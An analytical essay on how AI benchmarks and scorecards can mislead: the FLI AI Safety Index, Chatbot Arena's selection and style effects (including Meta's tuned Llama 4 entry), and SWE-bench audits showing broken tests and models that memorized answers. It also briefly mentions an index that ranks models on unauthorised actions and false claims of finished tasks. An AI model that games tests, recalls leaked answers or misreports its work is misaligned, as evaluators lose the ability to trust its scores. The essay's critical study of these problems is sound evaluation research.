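It is harder to say why the grades fell. xAI has the most visible reasons for its fall from D to F. It stopped answering the institute's survey, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. The other companies may have behaved worse, but the new indicators, a new reviewer or stricter standards among the returning reviewers could also have lowered their grades for things they were already doing.

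Reviewers weighed the new military indicator unevenly. According to the Future of Life Institute, they explicitly considered the issue only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work too. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain, a B-, so this may have had little effect on its grade. Even so, readers can't assume that every listed indicator affected every company's grade.

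The institute could test whether grading standards have changed by asking reviewers to regrade a few old evidence sheets with the companies' names removed. Even publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously would help, because readers could then separate the effect of a new reviewer from changes in returning reviewers' grades.

### Evidence borrowed from other scorecards

For the Safety Frameworks domain, the indicators came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI also shared the evidence behind its ratings. The institute's reviewers did the grading, so they could have judged a company's document correctly even if SaferAI had misjudged it. But if SaferAI had overlooked a document, the index could have missed it too, unless the institute's staff found it themselves.

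They would have been less likely to escape SaferAI's view of good risk management. Its indicators assess whether a company decides how much risk it will tolerate, turns that limit into measurable warning signs, and specifies a safeguard that each sign should trigger. Many engineers would recognise this approach, and without such triggers a company can decide under pressure that a risk is acceptable after all. But someone could reasonably object that nobody yet knows how to quantify the risk of losing control of an AI system. A company that took that view would probably do badly on both scorecards, and their agreement would be closer to one piece of evidence than two.

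To count safety research, the institute started from a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, whose AI Lab Watch project tracks what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. His list covered publications up to July 2025 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. The institute's staff extended it to May 2026 and added more companies. The extended list includes 46 publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies.

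These totals depend on one researcher's idea of what counts as safety research, and they give a major result the same weight as a minor one. But the reviewers didn't have to accept that idea. The list includes research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. One reviewer argued that interpretability was inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention".

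The institute chose which companies to grade partly by using Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered investment and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek stayed on the list although it had no model in Arena's top ten at the time. An error in Arena's ranking could change which companies get a grade, but wouldn't directly change the grades.

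### How a benchmark error could spread

Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are public benchmarks for AI safety or collections of them. Two come from the Stanford centre that helped to create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Kevin Klyman worked on both that index and one of the benchmarks. A third is a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. David Krueger, one of the panel's reviewers, initiated that organisation's public statement on AI risk. Another reviewer, Yi Zeng, led the Beijing researchers who scored countries on their readiness for AI's dangers. A fairly small group of people therefore helps to decide what safety means in several scorecards, though none of this suggests that anyone acted improperly.

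AI models made by OpenAI and Meta, two of the companies the index grades, judge the responses on four of the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark.

The scores from that benchmark include a likely error. Google's model scored 0.00 on one of the five tests, a multiple-choice test of social bias called BBQ. Guessing among the three answers would get about a third right. The test counts only exact matches, so the model may well have answered in the wrong format. Google's overall score of 0.87 is the average of the other four tests, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70.

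Mistral's model scored 0.14 on the same test, also well below chance, but its overall score of 0.67 includes that result. Leaving it out would raise Mistral to about 0.80, level with DeepSeek. The institute's staff took these results from Stanford at the end of May 2026, so any other scorecard that used them might have the same inconsistency. On the other Stanford benchmark, Google's overall score of 0.77 is lower than its score on any of the four parts, which is impossible for an average.

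Correcting these figures would probably not raise Mistral's grade, since it also had the worst overall result on the three other benchmarks. None of the four benchmarks had results for Meta's latest model, so the company's D- must rest on other evidence. Reviewers mentioned its record on children's safety, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million. Two companies' grades in this domain can therefore measure rather different things, even if safety benchmarks measure safety well.

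### Credit for answering the publisher

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own activities. One measures whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other measures whether it endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The indicator's definition describes a broad coalition of signatories and does not mention the institute's part in the letter, but the page with Cumming's announcement lists the statement among the institute's projects.

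If all ten indicators in the domain counted equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and moving one from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, so under equal weights, full credit for answering the survey could have turned its failing grade into a pass. Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can say whether it would have.

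The survey indicator is defensible because answering is a form of disclosure. The institute publishes the replies in full, and some are unflattering. OpenAI, for instance, said that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Counting silence against companies also gives them more reason to answer, which gives reviewers more information.

However, the replies already count as evidence elsewhere in the index. The institute's staff scored whistleblowing policies on 29 points, giving zero where they had no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy of its own for AI staff, but its survey answers helped it reach an average of 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. DeepSeek, which had no policy and did not reply, got zero. A separate indicator for replying therefore rewards companies twice for the same act. It also rewards cooperation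 with this publisher in particular, since a company that gave the same information to another researcher would get no credit for the reply.

The statement is harder to defend as an indicator. The institute argues that a public endorsement commits a company to restraint, and a company that wants to build superintelligence safely could fairly be expected to say when it would stop. But the statement proposes one contested policy, a ban. A company's leaders might oppose it because they doubt that governments could enforce it, and still take great care with their own systems. Refusing to sign also doesn't hide any information, so the indicator seems out of place in a domain about information sharing.

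Signing can't have helped anyone much so far. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and his company got a D for Information Sharing and a D- overall. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed.

A less obvious conflict arises from another indicator in the same domain, which grades companies on how they respond to proposed AI safety laws. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for such laws, so it grades companies on a political question on which it takes a side. Lobbying is relevant to safety, since a company that weakens a good law may do more harm than one with a poor internal policy. But the institute would be more persuasive if it reported companies' positions on these laws separately from the grade.

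### A panel with a shared worry, and Mistral's complaint

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, has publicly asked companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors.

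This probably affects Existential Safety most. No company scored above a D+ there, and six got an F. An A requires quantitative safeguards, and the institute found no public plan with numbers at any of the nine companies. Someone who considers loss of control unlikely would see less reason to mark a company down for lacking such a plan. But several of these companies say they are trying to build systems more capable than people, so it is fair to ask how they would control those systems.

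Leaving out the domain would change the letter grades more than the order. If domain grades follow the same cut-offs as overall grades, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+. The top four companies would stay in the same order. As with uniformly strict democracy raters, the ranking is more reliable than the claim that every company is far below an adequate standard.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls. It warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

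One indicator does count against Mistral for releasing its models' weights. It measures whether companies stop users from removing built-in safeguards, and anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. But two other indicators favour open models. One gives credit for letting users run a model privately, and the other counts downloadable weights as a form of access for safety researchers. Openness also can't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it signed a commitment that included publishing one.

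### Judging safety from public documents

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies tell it. For example, it had to accept Anthropic's and Meta's statements that they had substantially implemented their safety frameworks. It also left some important practices out of the index, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

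When a company publishes nothing about its practices, reviewers can't tell whether it has any, and they disagreed about how to handle this. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three got an F for governance. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, since companies in China may follow government standards instead of publishing voluntary promises. These summaries help with interpretation but don't show what the companies actually do.

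The AI Safety Index may therefore partly measure transparency. Five of its companies also appear in the transparency index's table of repeat participants. In 2025 the transparency scores put Anthropic first, followed by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The safety grades give the same order, except that OpenAI is ahead of Google. This may be because careful companies are also more open, or because reviewers gave better grades to companies that gave them more to read.

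Reviewers did sometimes look beyond the documents. Meta scored 4.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, not far behind the leaders, but reviewers marked it down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former director from criticising the company. This is an advantage of expert grading over a checklist like Doing Business, which often gave governments credit for a new law before anyone had implemented it. However, reviewers can take misconduct into account only when it becomes public, usually through journalists or a lawsuit.

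### What the grades have changed

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He pointed out that more than half the companies now took part, although there had been little or no interest at first. That suggests some companies care about the index. But participation has not grown recently. Five companies answered in December 2025 and five in July 2026, while the number of companies in the index rose from eight to nine. xAI dropped out between the two surveys, so at least one other company must have started answering.

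Companies have also improved their whistleblowing policies, which the index rewards. OpenAI updated its policy in January 2026, Anthropic added reporting channels in February, and Meta said it was writing rules for reporting AI risks. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is a more likely cause of at least some of these changes than the index. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Meta's planned rules cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the law's wording.

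The same is true of safety frameworks. Anthropic's compliance framework, last updated in March 2026, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as examples of large-scale harm. SB 53 uses the same figures, and Anthropic explains that they are statutory thresholds, which differ from those in its older voluntary policy. The institute links the recent new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

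Meta's promise to publish a detailed description of how its models should behave is a better candidate for the index's influence. The index has an indicator for such descriptions, and Meta had none to show in July. The European Union's code of practice calls for a similar description, but Meta declined to sign it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents, so Meta may just have been following its competitors. Interviews with the people who made the decision, like Kogen's for an earlier index, could help distinguish these explanations.

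The strongest evidence of the index's limits comes from promises to stop. The panel considers these essential, yet four of the highest-ranked companies have weakened them:

- Anthropic first promised to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of its policy commits it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors.
- OpenAI once allowed itself to deploy only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Since April 2025 it has said that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.
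- Google DeepMind's first framework said it "would" put development on hold if necessary. The second said its response "may" include this, and the latest versions contain no such commitment.
- In April 2026 Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most serious risk level with one to continue developing "with mitigations".

OpenAI's change was therefore over a year old when the July 2026 edition described the retreat, and an earlier edition could have influenced the company in that time. The grades did little to discourage any of these changes. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place, and Meta's grade improved. A company that pauses could lose its lead over its competitors, whereas breaking a promise to pause mainly affects its grades in two of six domains, where reviewers also consider many other things.

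The companies might have weakened their promises further if no one had criticized them publicly, and there is no comparison group to rule this out. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, but would do so only if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under conditions everyone could verify. The panel had asked each company for a promise it would keep regardless of what the others did.

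## Chatbot Arena: a public leaderboard and the models entered in it

The institute behind the AI Safety Index chose which companies to grade partly by their models' positions on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by public vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Unless voters recognise a model by its style, they can't simply repeat an earlier ranking, as academics filling in a reputation survey can.

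### From votes to ratings

Each model has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter prefers one model's answer to the other's:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

If model i has a rating of 1300 and model j has 1200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, model i should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. With a gap of 20 points, it should win only 53%.

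Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the operators calculate the ratings by logistic regression, which finds the ratings that best fit the recorded votes. Unlike a plain win rate, this method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. It can also rank two models that have never been paired, if they have had some of the same opponents. But it gives each model a single rating, so if one model writes better code and another writes better Russian, their order depends on what visitors ask.

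### Twenty-seven private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models. The paper discloses that several of them work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. It found that developers could test several unreleased models under code names and then make only the best-scoring one public.

To find out who was doing this, they sampled votes from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. They also attributed 16 variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for images to Meta, for a total of 43. Some of these attributions may be wrong, because models sometimes misidentify their makers.

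Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. A March 2024 post by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, mentions "preview testing" with commercial and open-source developers. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. Those labs may not have known they could ask, or may have had fewer models to test, so whether access was equal in practice remains disputed.

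### The best of ten

Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits ten variants that all have a true rating of 1300, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The developer can therefore expect the highest score to be about 1315, or 15 points too high.

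| Variants tested | Expected excess, standard error of 10 | Expected excess, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

When a model faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n points. Reaching a standard error of 10 points therefore takes about 1,200 votes, and halving it takes four times as many.

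Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. Arena answered that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. If the variants were equally good, a gain of 100 points from ten tests would require a standard error of about 65, far larger than expected after a thousand votes. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula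 gives about 14, so Arena's figure seems realistic if the variants are equally good.

Real variants usually differ, so part of the gain is genuine. If ten variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error was still 10, the best measured score would be about 34 points above the variants' average. About 27 of those points would reflect a better model and seven would be luck. This supports Arena's claim that testing helps developers find their best models, although "best" here means the model Arena's voters like most.

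### More votes for the leaders

Developers also learn from the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models received 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings the total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

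On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of votes, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This could produce a resource effect, because a high-ranking model brings its developer more user questions, which can help train the next model. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

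To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of the same small language model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared the copies' answers with those of a model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. Another AI model judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
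|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the general test score did not improve, so the copies had learned something specific to Arena's questions or to the kind of answer the judge preferred. Arena objected that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation could weaken once developers train for the test, so it doesn't show that people would have preferred the retrained models by the same margin. A trial with real Arena votes would settle the question, but neither side reports one.

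The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of open-source models, 88% of other models with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones. Removing models matters more when the questions change, because a retired model keeps a rating based on the old ones. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulation shows that removals could distort Arena's ranking, but it doesn't measure how much they have.

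### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

Voters don't always know which answer is correct, and they also respond to how an answer looks. In August 2024 LMSYS published a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and for three kinds of formatting: headings, bold text and lists. The regression treats each of these features as another competitor with its own strength. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, it attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model.

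The length variable is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. If these coefficients refer to one standard deviation of each feature, one standard deviation of extra length is equivalent to about 41 rating points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 56%.

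After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

The later analysis also covered emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify how cheerful each answer was. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a model rated 100 points above its opponent. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

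It is harder to say how well the adjustment works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case the adjustment takes away deserved credit. It also corrects only for features that someone has thought to count, and tone still mattered after the first version adjusted for length and formatting. A better test would show voters the same content at randomly chosen lengths, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run such trials.

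The sceptical paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users" rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. The studies of style partly support this, but they don't show that correctness matters little. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place after the adjustment for style, so substance and style evidently both affect votes.

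### The Llama 4 that topped the table

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how a developer could use these preferences. One of the new models, Maverick, ranked near the top of Arena, but Meta had entered an experimental version it had tuned for conversation rather than the version whose weights it released. The released version ranked far lower when Arena tested it later. The experimental version also dropped when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

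This was gaming in the sense used here, because customers could learn little from the high rank about the model they could download. Singh and colleagues, whose paper came out after the launch, point out that the public model was not guaranteed to match the one on the leaderboard. Choosing the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants would add only about 20 points by luck, so a real difference between the two versions explains such a large fall much better than the selection effect alone.

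### Harsher voters, a steady ranking

Voters' standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. This is close to having raters score the same vignettes repeatedly, which would help to test democracy scores.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters, identified by network address, also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language and difficulty of the questions, but they couldn't read the questions, so they may have missed some change in what people asked.

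The ranking held up better, with the stronger model in a pair winning the same share of decisive votes throughout 2024. Arena's ratings depend on which of two answers people prefer, so a general rise in standards should do them little harm, though it would do more to a letter grade like those in the AI Safety Index. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models, which cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

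### The rules in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the changes its critics wanted. According to its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ. This rule would have covered a case like Maverick's if Meta had entered the model in this way.

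Fresh votes reduce the selection effect. Suppose the top-scoring of ten variants is rated 15 points too high after 1,200 votes, and Arena then collects 2,000 more. Pooling all the votes would reduce the excess to about six points, while using only the new votes would reduce the expected excess to zero.

Arena also began publishing a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, which makes it easier to see when the order of two models could be due to chance.

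However, developers may still test multiple variants in private, and Arena gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. They regard hidden results as a distortion, while LMArena, as the company then called itself, described it as positive when early testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences". Better data won't resolve this part of the dispute, because it is about what the leaderboard is for.

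### From research project to company

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform's method, lists sponsors including Google and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, and the investment firm a16z. The Next Web (2026) reports that the project became a company in April 2025. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

| Date | New funding | Valuation | Annualised revenue around that time |
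|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | None from paid evaluations yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The May 2025 funding figure is from CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. The January figures are the company's own (LMArena, 2026), and the October figures are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The May 2025 valuation is an estimate based on the company's statement that its valuation had nearly tripled by January.

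The company works with developers including OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it now earns money from firms whose models it ranks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the paid service also provides samples of users' feedback, the kind of data that Singh and colleagues found useful for training. The World Bank had a similar conflict when it sold advice to governments that it ranked in Doing Business, but that income was small compared with its lending, whereas evaluations are Arena's main business. None of this shows that a client has received a better rank. The company publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and the leaderboard would soon lose its value to clients as well if people thought they could buy better ranks.

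Arena is also extending its rankings to safety. Alongside the October funding, it released an Alignment Index, which ranks models on problems such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished tasks. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports that OpenAI's models led the preliminary ranking, and quotes Arena's claim to be the "neutral third party" that the world needs. Users who prefer cheerful answers may not be good judges of whether a model has deceived them, so this ranking needs to be validated separately.

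### Do ranks move money?

People in the industry often say that Arena scores influence investment. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores, and TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says that Arena influences funding and product launches. Neither article measures the effect. Developers pay for evaluations, which shows that they value knowing what users prefer, but this would be useful to them even if no investor looked at the leaderboard.

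Researchers might fairly easily collect good evidence on whether a higher rank attracts customers or investment. When several models have nearly equal ratings, their order is largely due to chance, as it was for Cohere's two identical copies. Researchers could compare what happened to the higher-ranked and lower-ranked models in such groups. If the higher-ranked ones later attracted more customers or investment, the rank itself would be the likely reason.

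## Fixed test sets: SWE-bench Verified and the safety benchmarks

Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, but most benchmarks keep the same tasks for years. Fixed tasks make old and new scores easy to compare, but they also give the answers time to leak into training data. Even a carefully made test can quickly stop being useful. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, and 18 months later it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

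### Real bugs and their original fixes

The original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, consists of problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' programmers later fixed. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without being shown the tests. The changed code must pass the tests that the programmers wrote for their own fix, as well as older tests for the rest of the software.

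The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so another fix that works just as well can fail them. One test required the exact wording of a warning message that wasn't in the issue report.

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, which it treats as a possible danger, so it joined the benchmark's makers in removing unfair problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers examined 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI dropped any problem in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, up from 16% of the original. The new set contained more easy problems, but the pass rate also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible ones. OpenAI warned at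 the time that large models had probably seen some of the problems in training, because the projects are public.

Developers soon reported a SWE-bench Verified score with each major model. The best score was 74.9% by the second half of 2025 and rose only to 80.9% over the next six months.

### What the 2026 audit found

The slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining problems were too hard for models or impossible for anyone. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features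 that the description left out.

That comes to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the full set even if the other 362 have no faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%, because the projects' maintainers had approved every fix and three people had checked every problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the page still gives the old estimate.

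If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the leading models were close to the maximum. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

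OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the problems. All three had memorized some of them. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, and Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed them. This is convincing evidence of leakage, but OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorization from the published scores.

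OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its evidence counts against its own models too. It also gave up a widely used test that it had helped create, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the publisher effect.

### The replacement lasts less than five months

Instead, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this set too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

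These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken ones. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

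Faulty tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The February audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

### Four causes of drift

Researchers can detect leakage, in which a model recalls answers from its training, by comparing its results on old and new tasks of the same kind.

Faulty items are in the set from the start, but they matter more as models improve. When GPT-4o scored 33.2% in 2024, it failed 334 problems, and the 82 faulty ones could explain at most a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 problems, and the faulty ones could explain most of them. In 2026, these faults could therefore account for most of the differences between leading models' scores.

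A test is saturated when the best models approach the highest score it allows. The models may still be improving, but their scores can't show it, and the gaps between them shrink until they are no larger than chance alone would produce. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so if two models score about 80%, a one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

A developer can also train a model for the test without using any of the answers, for example by having it practise on thousands of similar repairs to Python projects. The model does get better at such repairs, but perhaps not at designing a new program or working in another language. To find out, researchers would have to test other kinds of software work, because the model would also do well on new tasks of the same kind.

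OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence shows that exposure helped, but not that it caused most of the gains. On SWE-bench Pro, leakage was rarer and no model could reproduce a complete fix, yet scores rose by 57 points in eight months. Better programming ability, training aimed at such tasks and lax tests probably explain much of that rise, but the audits don't show how much each contributed.

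### New photographs, nearly the same order

A drifting benchmark can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. The best-known evidence that it can comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test for object-recognition programs. Researchers had compared so many programs on the same photographs that some of the apparent progress might have come from keeping whatever happened to score well, as a developer could with repeated private entries on Arena.

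In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the programs' ranking stayed largely the same. A program that beat another by one point on the old photographs typically beat it by slightly more than a point on the new ones. These leads should have shrunk if the progress had come from fitting the old photographs, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

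This pattern is close to a straight line:

new score = a + b × old score

As long as b is positive, the line changes every score but not their order, just as uniformly stricter raters would lower every country's democracy score without changing the ranks. Two models swap places only if their departures from the line are large enough to reverse the gap it predicts between them.

Leakage can cause such departures. The ImageNet programs had not trained on the test photographs, whereas language models learn from much of the public internet, and some developers filter their data more carefully than others. Suppose model A scores 78 and model B scores 74 on the old tasks, and new tasks are hard enough to lower both scores by 12 points. If another six of A's points came from memorizing the old tasks, A would score 60 on the new ones and B would score 62.

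The broad order of language models seems stable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a knowledge test and a reasoning test ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. If whole benchmarks are nearly interchangeable, replacing the tasks within one should rarely change which models look strong and which look weak.

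But this agreement comes from comparing very unequal models. The largest open model in Desai and colleagues' study was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Telling such models apart is as easy as telling Denmark from South Sudan in a corruption index, but customers usually want to compare a few leading models.

Small changes in how researchers ask the questions can also affect rankings. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with Stanford's published results on 14 shared benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the other four, where a model had to write its answer in an exact form. The lower figure is probably because Stanford had shown the models worked examples first. Both figures are rough, since only three models appeared in both sets of results. For language models, large differences in rank are probably reliable, but a fixed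 and public test is weak evidence about which of two closely ranked models is better.

### Safety scores that follow capability

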